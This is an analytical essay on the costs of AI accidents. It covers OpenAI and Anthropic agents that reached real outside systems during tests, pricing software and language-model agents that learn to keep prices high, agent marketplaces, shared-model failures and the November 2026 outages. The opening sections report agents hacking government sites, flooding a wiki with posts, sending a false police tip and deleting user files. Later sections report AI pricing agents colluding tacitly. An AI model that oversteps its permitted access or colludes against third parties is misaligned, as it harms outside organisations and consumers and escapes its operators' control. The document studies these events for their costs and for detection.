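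Outsiders found some of the cases before OpenAI disclosed them. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) covers research that identified undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. Another group discovered about 17,000 posts by agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The direct damage to a nearly abandoned wiki was presumably tiny, but outsiders had to spend time finding and reconstructing what happened.

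Anthropic's agents caused similar accidents. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, says that Anthropic's Claude models and a Google Gemini model reached real systems at three outside companies during tests. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

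### The cost of finding out what happened

OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes of records. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, gives the same daily cost as Bot Mutiny. At $500,000 a day, a 30-day review would cost $15 million, or $150,000 for each of 100 notified organisations. A 100-day review would cost $50 million, or $1 per gigabyte.

The investigation has very probably cost more than the damage found so far, and apparently much more. Reading old bushfire data costs the government of New South Wales little unless somebody misuses the information, and nobody has published an estimate of what any of the intrusions cost. But the review is meant to find harm that nobody yet knows about, and the comparison would change if it found one serious case.

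Investigating an accident can cost more than the damage it caused, because investigators have to check every run in which an agent might have done harm. Suppose a company has records of 10 million agent runs, and 100 of them reached an outside system and caused $1,000 of damage each, or $100,000 in total. Checking every run at $1 each would cost $10 million. Even if a reliable filter ruled out 95 per cent of the runs, checking the rest would cost $500,000, five times the damage.

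If a company records which outside systems an agent contacts and checks the list each day, it can investigate a few runs while people remember them, rather than searching the whole archive three months later. Daily checks cost money even when nothing goes wrong, but the records could also have other uses, such as helping insurers set prices.

OpenAI's figure calls for some caution because a company can value its own computing at the market price or at what it costs to run, and the two may differ widely. OpenAI had also just apologised, which gave it a reason to show how much it was spending. Whatever the exact sum, most of it is a real economic loss rather than a transfer, though some of the work may have lasting value if it produces better ways to detect future cases.

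The daily figure also covers only OpenAI's costs. Every organisation that receives a notification has to find out what the agents saw or changed, whether they left anything behind and who else to tell. If 100 organisations each spent 300 hours on this at $100 an hour, the total would be $3 million. This is an external cost, because the organisations did not choose to take part in OpenAI's tests, and they bear it even if they find that nothing happened. Prompt notification reduces the cost, because an organisation notified within a week has fewer records to search.

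### Why counts of incidents give no failure rate

Public cases are good evidence of how agents fail, but poor evidence of how often they do. Crane's post about a deletion had more than 6.8 million views, while a deletion that a backup fixes usually stays private. Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including a deletion that cost $57,000, but an angry customer's list of failures doesn't show how often the tool works.

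Incident databases also count incidents differently. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines several developers' losses in one entry, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* covers only Shumer's. Counting OECD entries would therefore give one accident in July, whereas Ticong describes three. By contrast, the OECD's PocketOS entry makes the loss look larger than it was.

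OpenAI's count of more than 100 has similar limits. It is the number of organisations notified by a certain date, and one organisation may have suffered several intrusions. It will also rise as the review continues, even if the agents cause no new intrusions. A company that investigates thoroughly will therefore appear to have more accidents than one that does not investigate.

These counts also leave out the number of uses. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI calls the deletions extremely rare but gives no rate. To know their risk, users would need a rate for their own settings. For example, if there were five deletions in a million sessions, the overall rate would be one in 200,000. But if only 10,000 of those sessions had full access and no protections, and all five deletions occurred in them, the rate for those sessions would be one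 in 2,000.

The share of companies that report an AI agent accident in a survey depends on how much they use agents, as well as on how reliable the agents are. If every agent run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident, a firm with 1,000 runs a year has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one accident, and a firm with 100,000 runs has about a 63 per cent chance. A rise in the share from one year to the next could therefore mean that agents became less reliable, or only that firms used them more.

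Surveys also depend on respondents knowing what their agents are doing. Cross cites a survey by ArmorCode, a security software company, in which 86 per cent of security leaders claimed to have a complete inventory of their AI. The figure measures their confidence, since a security leader cannot list an agent that a colleague installed without telling anyone. Crane, if asked what his token could do, would have given an honest but wrong answer. ArmorCode also sells products to people who worry about such risks, so it has an interest in alarming results, although this result is reassuring.

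Tests before release have one advantage, which is that the developer knows how many attempts the model made. According to Ticong, OpenAI's tests found GPT-5.6 slightly less reliable than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at leaving protected data alone. Test tasks may be harder or easier than ordinary work, so comparing the two models is more useful than looking at either score alone. People also delete live databases by mistake, but nobody has a good error rate for them either, so neither score can be compared with human error.

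## Many agents interacting: pricing algorithms and simulated markets

PocketOS lost its database because one agent sent one bad command. Several agents can also cause harm together when none of them malfunctions, as in the Flash Crash of 2010. Many shops and petrol stations already use software that sets their prices in response to rivals' prices, and companies are building AI agents that will shop, negotiate and pay on people's behalf. Losses from such interactions can be much harder to see than a deleted database, because a driver who pays three cents too much for a litre of petrol has no incident to report.

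### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides multi-agent failures into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues gave one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 extra training on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy extra training on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Without the extra training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. With it, they failed in 31 of 40, although each copy had learned a good rule. Similarly, a supplier's agent and a factory's agent might share the goal of an on-time delivery but read "03/04" as different dates, leaving the factory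 idle for a month.

Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Suppose 20 people's assistants each book ten tables and cancel nine of them at the last minute. If the restaurants cannot refill 60 of the 180 cancelled tables, and lose $40 in profit on each, they lose $2,400 in total. Other diners also stay at home because every restaurant looked full. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

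Collusion is cooperation that is undesirable, usually because it harms a third party. The standard example is sellers who together keep prices high at their customers' expense.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI improves, because agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since a more capable agent is better at pursuing its owner's interests against everyone else's. Of the three, collusion has the best evidence, because economists have studied it in simulations and in a real market.

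### How a program learns to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simulated firms repeatedly set prices for competing products, each using a simple learning program. The programs could not communicate, had no instructions to collude and started with no information about the market.

They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of scores for every action in every situation. Here the action was one of 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices the two firms had charged in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices to choose from, each table held 3,375 scores. A score estimates the total profit that will follow from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After each period, the program updates the score for the price it has just charged:

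*new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this period + δ × best score in the new situation)*

The number α (0.15 in the main experiment) determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ (0.95) determines how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random to test the result, and it does this less often over time.

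The last term of the formula makes collusion possible because it links today's price to what the rival will do tomorrow. Suppose the market has 1,000 potential customers and each product costs $1 to make. Under the experiment's demand formula, the competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price if they set prices only once, is about $1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92.

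If both firms charge $1.78, a common result in the experiment, each earns $323 per period. A firm that cuts its price to $1.60 earns $355, so a program that ignored the future would make the cut. But the cut also changes the situation. Say the best score is 6,460 while both prices are high and 6,220 just after a cut. Charging $1.78 again is then worth 323 + 0.95 × 6,460 = 6,460, and cutting is worth only 355 + 0.95 × 6,220 = 6,264, or 3 per cent less. (The two scores are invented, but the 3 per cent loss is close to what Calvano and colleagues measured.)

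The score after a cut is lower because the rival responds. The researchers showed this by waiting until the programs had settled and then forcing one to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut lost money for the firm that made it.

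Economists call this a reward-punishment scheme, but the programs don't need any concept of punishment. Each has learned by trial and error that a low price is the most profitable response once prices have fallen, because a firm usually does best to charge a low price when its rival is about to do the same.

Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the programs gained. The share was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on α and the amount of experimenting, and 85 per cent in the main experiment. It was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

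High prices alone don't prove collusion. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other. If one bot always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 per cent more, a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds, and neither seller earns anything from it. Calvano and colleagues ruled out this kind of mistake by checking that each program was charging close to the most profitable price, given what the other did. They also ran versions in which collusion could not work. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and so could not respond to a cut, made little more than competitive profits, as did programs that gave little weight to the future.

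### The objection about speed, and language models

The most common doubt about these results is that Q-learning is too slow to matter. With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to stabilise, or about eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, but a firm would still have to tolerate a long period of random prices, during which a rival could exploit it. Training the programs in a simulation first helps only partly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

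Large language models avoid most of this problem because their developers have already trained them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that one model can work in many markets with instructions in ordinary language. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether such models also keep prices high.

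A copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price in the same kind of simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, each copy received its firm's costs, recent prices and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a machine. The two copies could communicate only through their prices.

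Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually sells more of the product. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the monopoly level. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competitors, so a ban on instructions to collude would not cover either.

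The models' notes suggested a reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Like the PocketOS agent's account of why it had deleted the database, such notes may not reflect what caused the behavior, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they affected prices. They reset runs to an early period, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the runs continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is strong evidence that the notes influenced prices, although it does not explain why the models' training inclined them to avoid price wars.

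Fish and colleagues report that their results with GPT-4, now an old model, also hold with the much more capable GPT-5.2. The results hold, too, when the two firms use different pricing agents, when demand is noisy and when one firm's product is more popular. At one price a day, 300 periods take ten months, so the objection about slow learning carries little weight against language models.

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues tested complications one at a time, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out lasting changes in one firm's costs. With such changes, a rival could not tell whether a firm had cut its price to win customers or because its supplies had become cheaper. Collusion weakened most in the test where a firm entered and left the market at random. The profit gain fell to less than 60 per cent, and many price cuts became profitable.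 In a real market, customers may also switch to a shop whose owner sets prices by hand.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, provides the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public database, which helps researchers but also lets each station's software track its rivals' prices.

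No list existed of which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, explain the method in an article that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four things:

1. how many times a day a station changed its price;
2. how fast it responded to competitors;
3. how it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil;
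4. how it reacted to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in summer 2017, when the software came onto the market.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might both buy the software and raise the station's earnings in other ways. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, and that decision should have little to do with any one station's manager.

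Adoption raised margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices) by roughly 15 per cent on average. The effect was much stronger for stations with competitors than for those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, in which case they rose by almost 40 per cent compared with similar markets where no station did.

This pattern is more informative than the average because, if the software had only become better at predicting demand, a station without competitors should have gained as much as any other, and one station in a pair should have gained even if the other hadn't adopted the software. An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) adds two details that fit the simulations. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a pair had adopted the software. Stations in such pairs also became more likely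 to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

The size of the effect is less certain. The 2021 draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and found an average increase in margins of 9 per cent. For pairs in which both stations adopted, it found 38 per cent, while Hammond and colleagues quote 28 per cent from a 2020 draft. All versions show an increase, but its size depends partly on which stations count as adopters. The effect may also differ between countries. Only a handful of Swedish stations used AI pricing between 2021 and 2023, and their margins were on average somewhat lower with it.

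The cause of the increase is also uncertain. Programs that had each learned to match price cuts would produce this pattern, but so could other mechanisms. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows that software that responds very quickly can raise prices without traditional collusive strategies, because a slower rival knows that a price cut will win it few customers. A shared supplier could also explain the increase, as Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov could not observe which program each station used, and they recommend that competition authorities find out. They also know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software firm broke competition law.

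### How much of the overcharge is a real loss?

Most of what buyers lose through higher prices is a transfer to the sellers. The true loss comes from purchases that no longer happen, even though the buyer valued the product at more than it cost to make. The demand formula that Calvano and colleagues used makes it possible to calculate both. For a market with 1,000 potential customers, the results for one period are:

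| | Competitive price ($1.47) | Price held up ($1.78) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Units sold | 943 | 828 | −115 |
| Buyers' gain from trade | $715 | $440 | −$275 |
| Sellers' profit | $446 | $646 | +$200 |
| **Total for society** | **$1,161** | **$1,086** | **−$75** |

Buyers lose $275, but $200 of that goes to the sellers. The economic loss is $75, or 27 per cent of what buyers lose.

For petrol the share is probably much smaller, because most people have to drive to work whatever a litre costs. In the 2021 draft, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre in two-station markets where both stations adopted, or €1.28 on a 40-litre tank. If such a market sells 10 million litres a year and the higher price reduces sales by 1 per cent, drivers pay about €317,000 more for the petrol they still buy. The true loss on the 100,000 litres they no longer buy is about €10,000, leaving aside fuel tax and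 pollution.

In housing, shared pricing software could cause a real economic loss. Fisher (2025) describes American lawsuits that accuse landlords and hotels of sending private data to a shared pricing service and accepting the prices it recommended. The plaintiffs say this raised prices and left more units vacant. The extra rent on an occupied flat is a transfer, but a flat left empty when somebody would have paid a fair price to live there is a real loss. These are allegations, and they concern a service that firms knew they were sharing, not programs that learned to collude by themselves.

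Higher prices count as an AI accident only if nobody intended them. If a petrol station buys pricing software to save staff time and ends up overcharging because its rival did the same, that is an accident, but not if it bought the software because it had heard that it stops price wars. The two cases look the same to an outsider, and the law in most countries treats both leniently because it prohibits agreements between competitors rather than high prices themselves.

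Unlike Zillow, which lost money from its own errors, a firm whose software overcharges customers makes more profit and has little reason to investigate, so somebody else has to check. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated version of its market, which nobody can do with a human manager. A test could force a rival's price down for one period, as the researchers did, and observe the program's response. A US Justice Department official, quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

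### Markets run by AI agents

Pricing programs act only for sellers. If buyers also use agents, the two sides can negotiate directly, and a buyer's agent could question a hundred restaurants in the time a person takes to phone one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and an AI agent represented each customer and business.

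A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, sent messages to restaurants' agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers valued a purchase at twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and at zero otherwise. They measured the total value customers received minus what customers paid, and ran each experiment five times. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and several smaller open models.

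When the directory returned the three best matches for a request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the leading companies' models still did better than a customer who knew the menus and prices and picked the cheapest restaurant without knowing which ones had outdoor seating or music.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' net benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see. Gemini contacted all of them and did not choose any better.

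A second weakness, a bias toward the first offer, probably contributed. When several businesses made offers, the agents chose the first to arrive between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and often ignored the third completely. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they found the bias in every model they tested. By contrast, the leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results. They could compare businesses in a list that arrived all at once, but usually didn't wait for a second offer.

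The cost to society depends on what the customer ends up with. Suppose a meal is worth $20 to a customer if it meets the requirements, and costs a restaurant $6 to make:

| Agent's purchase | Customer | Restaurant | Society |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right meal at $10 | +$10 | +$4 | +$14 |
| Right meal at $13, from the first to reply | +$7 | +$7 | +$14 |
| Meal that lacks a required dish, at $10 | −$10 | +$4 | −$6 |

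Paying $13 instead of $10 transfers $3 from the customer to the seller. Buying the wrong meal wastes the food and leaves the customer without what they wanted, which makes society $20 poorer than the right purchase would have. The experiment's main measure covers only the customer's gains and losses, so a 44 per cent fall in it could be mostly overpayment or mostly useless purchases, and doesn't show that the value of the market fell by 44 per cent.

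A preference for the first offer would also shift business spending toward speed. If 300 restaurants each paid $50 a month for faster replies and none gained a lasting lead, together they would waste $15,000 a month, because the meals would be no better. A marketplace could cheaply prevent this race for speed by holding all offers for a minute and releasing them together. Like the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's five-second pause in 2010, this would loosen the coupling between the agents, and customers would hardly notice the wait.

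The models in the experiment all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may already be less likely to take the first acceptable offer. The agents also had no chance to learn from bad purchases, as a real customer's agent presumably would. The experiment had no human shoppers, who also tend to take the first acceptable offer when busy. It therefore shows how far the agents fell short of the best possible choice, but not whether they did worse than the people they might replace.

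These purchases were simulated, so no real customer lost money. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China. They also cite research from 2026 in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Collusion could explain this, but so could better forecasts or a tendency of growing firms to buy new software. Calculating a real loss would require knowing what prices would have been without the agents. The German study is useful for this because it has a full record of prices before and after adoption. News-based collections such as the OECD's incident monitor are unlikely to help, because no service stops and no single customer loses enough to complain.

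### A hundred firms and one model

Agents can also fail together without interacting, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, 100 firms might each rely on an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. They might all use different systems that fail independently, or they might all use the same model, which fails for everyone or for no one.

| | Independent systems | One shared model |
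|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of failures per year | 365 | 365 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99% |
| Days with five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail on a given day | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

Suppose 100 firms each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the systems share a model and fail together, all 100 fail on the same day three or four times a year. This would almost certainly never happen if they failed independently, because the chance on any given day would be 0.01^100. A typical firm notices no difference, because its own system fails on an average of 3.65 days a year in both cases.

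If each failure costs society $10,000 regardless of what happens elsewhere, both arrangements cost $3.65 million a year. The shared model costs more if failures do more damage when they coincide. They often will, because the customers of a firm that fails alone can normally go to a rival. If rivals can replace 80 per cent of what the failed firm would have supplied, a failure on its own costs society only $2,000, and independent failures cost $730,000 a year. When every firm fails at once, customers have no rival to turn to, so each failure costs the full $10,000 and the yearly total is $3.65 million, five times as much.

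Repair costs, however, favor a shared model. A hundred different systems each have their own flaws, so each failure has to be investigated separately. The supplier of a shared model can investigate once and fix the flaw for everybody. If an investigation costs $10,000, independent systems need 365 a year, for a total cost of $4.38 million. The shared model needs fewer than four, for a total of $3.69 million. In this example, sharing is cheaper whenever an investigation costs more than about $8,100.

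A shared model may also be more reliable, because its supplier can afford more testing than any single firm could. Excluding investigations, it would have to fail one-fifth as often, on 0.2 per cent of days, to match the independent systems' $730,000. A small firm that avoids depending on a large supplier could easily build a system that fails more than five times as often as the shared model.

Much of the benefit of variety comes from the first few alternatives. If five models each served 20 of the firms and failed independently, all 100 firms would fail on the same day about once in 27 million years. When one model failed, the other 80 firms would each need to serve about a fifth more customers than usual to replace 80 per cent of the lost supply. If they had that much spare capacity, society's loss would be the same $730,000 as with a hundred separate systems, and there would be far fewer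 failures to investigate. The calculation assumes that the five models are independent, but they can still fail together if all five run in the same data centre or use the same open-source code.

Financial reserves are harder to arrange than backup services. An insurer that covered all 100 firms for $10,000 each would need $1 million ready in case the shared model failed, whereas with independent systems it would rarely need more than $50,000. This difference helps explain insurers' dispute over clients who share an AI supplier.

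Differences between agents can also cause failures when the agents have to work together. The two driving models in Hammond and colleagues' experiment failed because they had learned different rules. Two copies trained on the same rule would have pulled over to the same side. Firms can avoid much of this problem by agreeing on rules for how their agents interact, such as a single date format, while still buying the models from different suppliers.

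## The outages of November 2026 and the rush to fix flaws found by AI

On 12 November 2026 a fault at Microsoft cut off e-mail for customers in 74 countries. Within a week, failures had also hit US air traffic, several large banks, United Airlines, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency. Many people suspected AI. Members of Congress reportedly heard that staff were installing fixes faster than they could test them because AI models had found so many security flaws in existing software, and that no AI system had malfunctioned.

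The explanation is plausible for the banks and the NSA, but Microsoft's outage seems to have had a different cause. Published estimates of that outage's cost range from under $100 million to $7 billion, mostly because they measure different things.

### Microsoft's day without e-mail

Microsoft 365 is a bundle of office software with more than 450 million commercial users. Its e-mail service, Exchange Online, is close to the single shared supplier in the example of the hundred firms. Hinton (2026), in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*, reports on a scan of 50,000 randomly chosen companies by Cyberwrite, which sells risk analysis to insurers. Cyberwrite found that half of the companies used Exchange Online, with the share ranging from 31 per cent in Spain to 71 per cent in Australia.

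Requests to Exchange Online pass through gateway servers, which Microsoft updated in July. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a defect that made tasks on a server wait for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worst on newer machines with many processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker ones.

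Microsoft (2026) published its final post-incident report on 20 November. It lists three conditions that together set off the defect:

1. planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity;
2. traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, had shifted to the Exchange gateways;
3. North American use was at its peak.

Without the defect, the gateways would have handled all three at once. The preliminary report, five days earlier, had instead attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, which took out nearly 14 per cent of the servers.

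When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours more than 80 per cent of the gateways were unresponsive. Those that engineers brought back failed again under the backlog of requests. Microsoft would normally have undone the change quickly, but this one was months old, so its engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

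This accident was probably avoidable, and so not a "normal accident" in Perrow's sense, because a load test on the newest servers might well have exposed the defect. It still unfolded much as his theory describes, with small faults combining in a way nobody expected and then spreading quickly. As with Knight Capital's Power Peg, the faulty code had done no harm until conditions changed.

365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, though its severity varied by region and some users had partial access. Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on 14 November, after clearing the e-mail backlog. The luxury group Richemont and the truck maker Workhorse had to delay their financial results, and Britain's National Health Service rescheduled some procedures, according to Day, Anderson and Constantz (2026) in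 *Microsoft Says Services Fully Restored After Outage Roiled World*. McGreevy (2026) reports in *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic service outage* that Microsoft later declared a "Code Red", an urgent internal effort to deal with the failure.

### The other failures that week

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted flights nationwide for hours. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Chase customers had trouble accessing their money, the NSA's classified network failed, and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay went down. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that a system failure at United Airlines caused flight delays and cancellations.

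None of these organisations called its outage an attack. Most blamed system upgrades that went wrong, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told reporters he was 98 per cent certain this was not a cyberattack, and spoke of "new technology" going on top of "really old computer systems". Other administration officials said the outages were not connected.

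Whether so many failures in one week could be a coincidence depends on how common such failures are. If outages of this size happen at random 30 times a year, a calendar week with six or more will come about once in 600 years, but at 100 times a year it will come roughly every year and a half. Nobody has a reliable count, and journalists presumably look harder for outages in the week after a huge one.

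Large outages happened before the rush to fix AI-found flaws. The FAA also stopped flights nationwide in January 2023, when a system that sends notices to pilots failed. Fortune (2023) reported that people with long careers in aviation could not recall a technology breakdown of that size, and that the agency's technology had long been a concern. Exchange Online had three other outages in 2026, including one of more than 15 hours that Cyberwrite attributes to the handling of security certificates.

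### What banks and the NSA reportedly told Congress

The AI explanation for the outages comes mainly from a Washington Sun report. Three people familiar with private conversations told the newspaper that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on hurried fixes for flaws found by AI models, saying the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A congressional official added that organisations were trying to install many fixes at once.

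A second source supports part of this. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked badly installed patches (software repairs) to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had failures that week. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages, although his company could gain sales from customers' worries about security.

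Crosscheck, a little-known fact-checking site, rates the Washington Sun's claim misleading in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), because official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. It also calls unproven the broader idea that the whole wave of outages had one AI-related cause.

Public statements deserve some weight, but a bank has an obvious reason not to announce that it broke its own systems while fixing security flaws. Warner's office is well placed to hear from the NSA, but its statement is second-hand and may be based on the same conversations the Washington Sun described. The explanation that patches caused the outages is therefore credible but unconfirmed for the banks and the NSA.

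It fits Microsoft's case badly. Early accounts blamed a network capacity upgrade, and the final report blames the July defect and the three conditions that exposed it. Neither explanation involves AI. Tangermann's headline attributes "the massive outages" in general to AI, which goes well beyond the evidence.

### Why more repairs can cause more outages

The number of fixes has grown sharply. Microsoft, which releases most of its security fixes once a month, fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and a record 1,400 or so in October 2026. The previous record, set a month earlier, was nearly 1,000. By October, according to Runtime's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026), Microsoft had issued more patches in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

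In November 2026 Clubic, a French technology site, reported that the year's total of recorded flaws in all software had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Much of the increase comes from AI models that search code for flaws. Tangermann cites Anthropic's claim that one of them, Claude Mythos, found more than 10,000.

Finding a flaw is quicker than fixing it, because somebody must write a repair, check that it works, and find out what else it affects. In a bank, for example, a program from the 1980s may depend on odd behaviour that the repair removes. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches".

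Suppose that each repair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage at a particular bank. If the bank installs 170 repairs a month, it has a 1.7 per cent chance of at least one such outage. With 1,400 repairs the chance is 13 per cent. If hurried testing doubles the risk of each repair, it rises to 24 per cent. (No bank needs every Microsoft repair, but banks also have many other suppliers.)

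Repairs can also interfere with each other. There are 14,365 possible pairs among 170 repairs and 979,300 among 1,400, or 68 times as many. Nobody can test them all. The two repairs in most pairs are unrelated, but engineers do not always know which pairs are the exceptions.

Attackers have similar tools, so staff have little time to test fixes before installing them. Once a supplier publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and AI has made it much faster to develop an attack from it. A bank that waits a month to install the fix may be leaving a publicly known flaw open to attack.

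A large backlog remains. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws in a critical review that Infosecurity Magazine covered in November 2026. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix.

Fixing these flaws is expensive even if nothing breaks. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Mythos had exposed. If each person costs $150,000 a year (an invented figure), the bank is spending $600 million a year. That could easily exceed what its outage cost, though the spending also makes its software safer.

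### The cost of leaving flaws open

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts that hurried fixes "can break things" but does not see this as a failure. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then decline as firms fix the underlying problems.

A successful attack can be expensive. The medical manufacturer Boston Scientific told investors that it would miss its 2026 financial targets after an attack in August disrupted its production and shipping. But this example doesn't show how much patching faster would help, since attackers also get in by other means, such as stolen passwords.

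The choice is usually between patching now and patching later. Suppose a bank has a patch for an old system that few people understand. Installing it today carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage that costs $10 million. Testing it for a week first cuts that chance to 1 in 10,000, which saves $9,000 on average, before counting the testers' time. If a break-in would cost $100 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the week is below about 1 in 11,000.

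For most flaws the chance is probably lower than that. According to Clubic, VulnCheck found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent despite the surge. That would be about 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026, spread across all the world's software. The chance is much higher for a flaw that attackers are already using against banks, and a bank should patch such a flaw at once.

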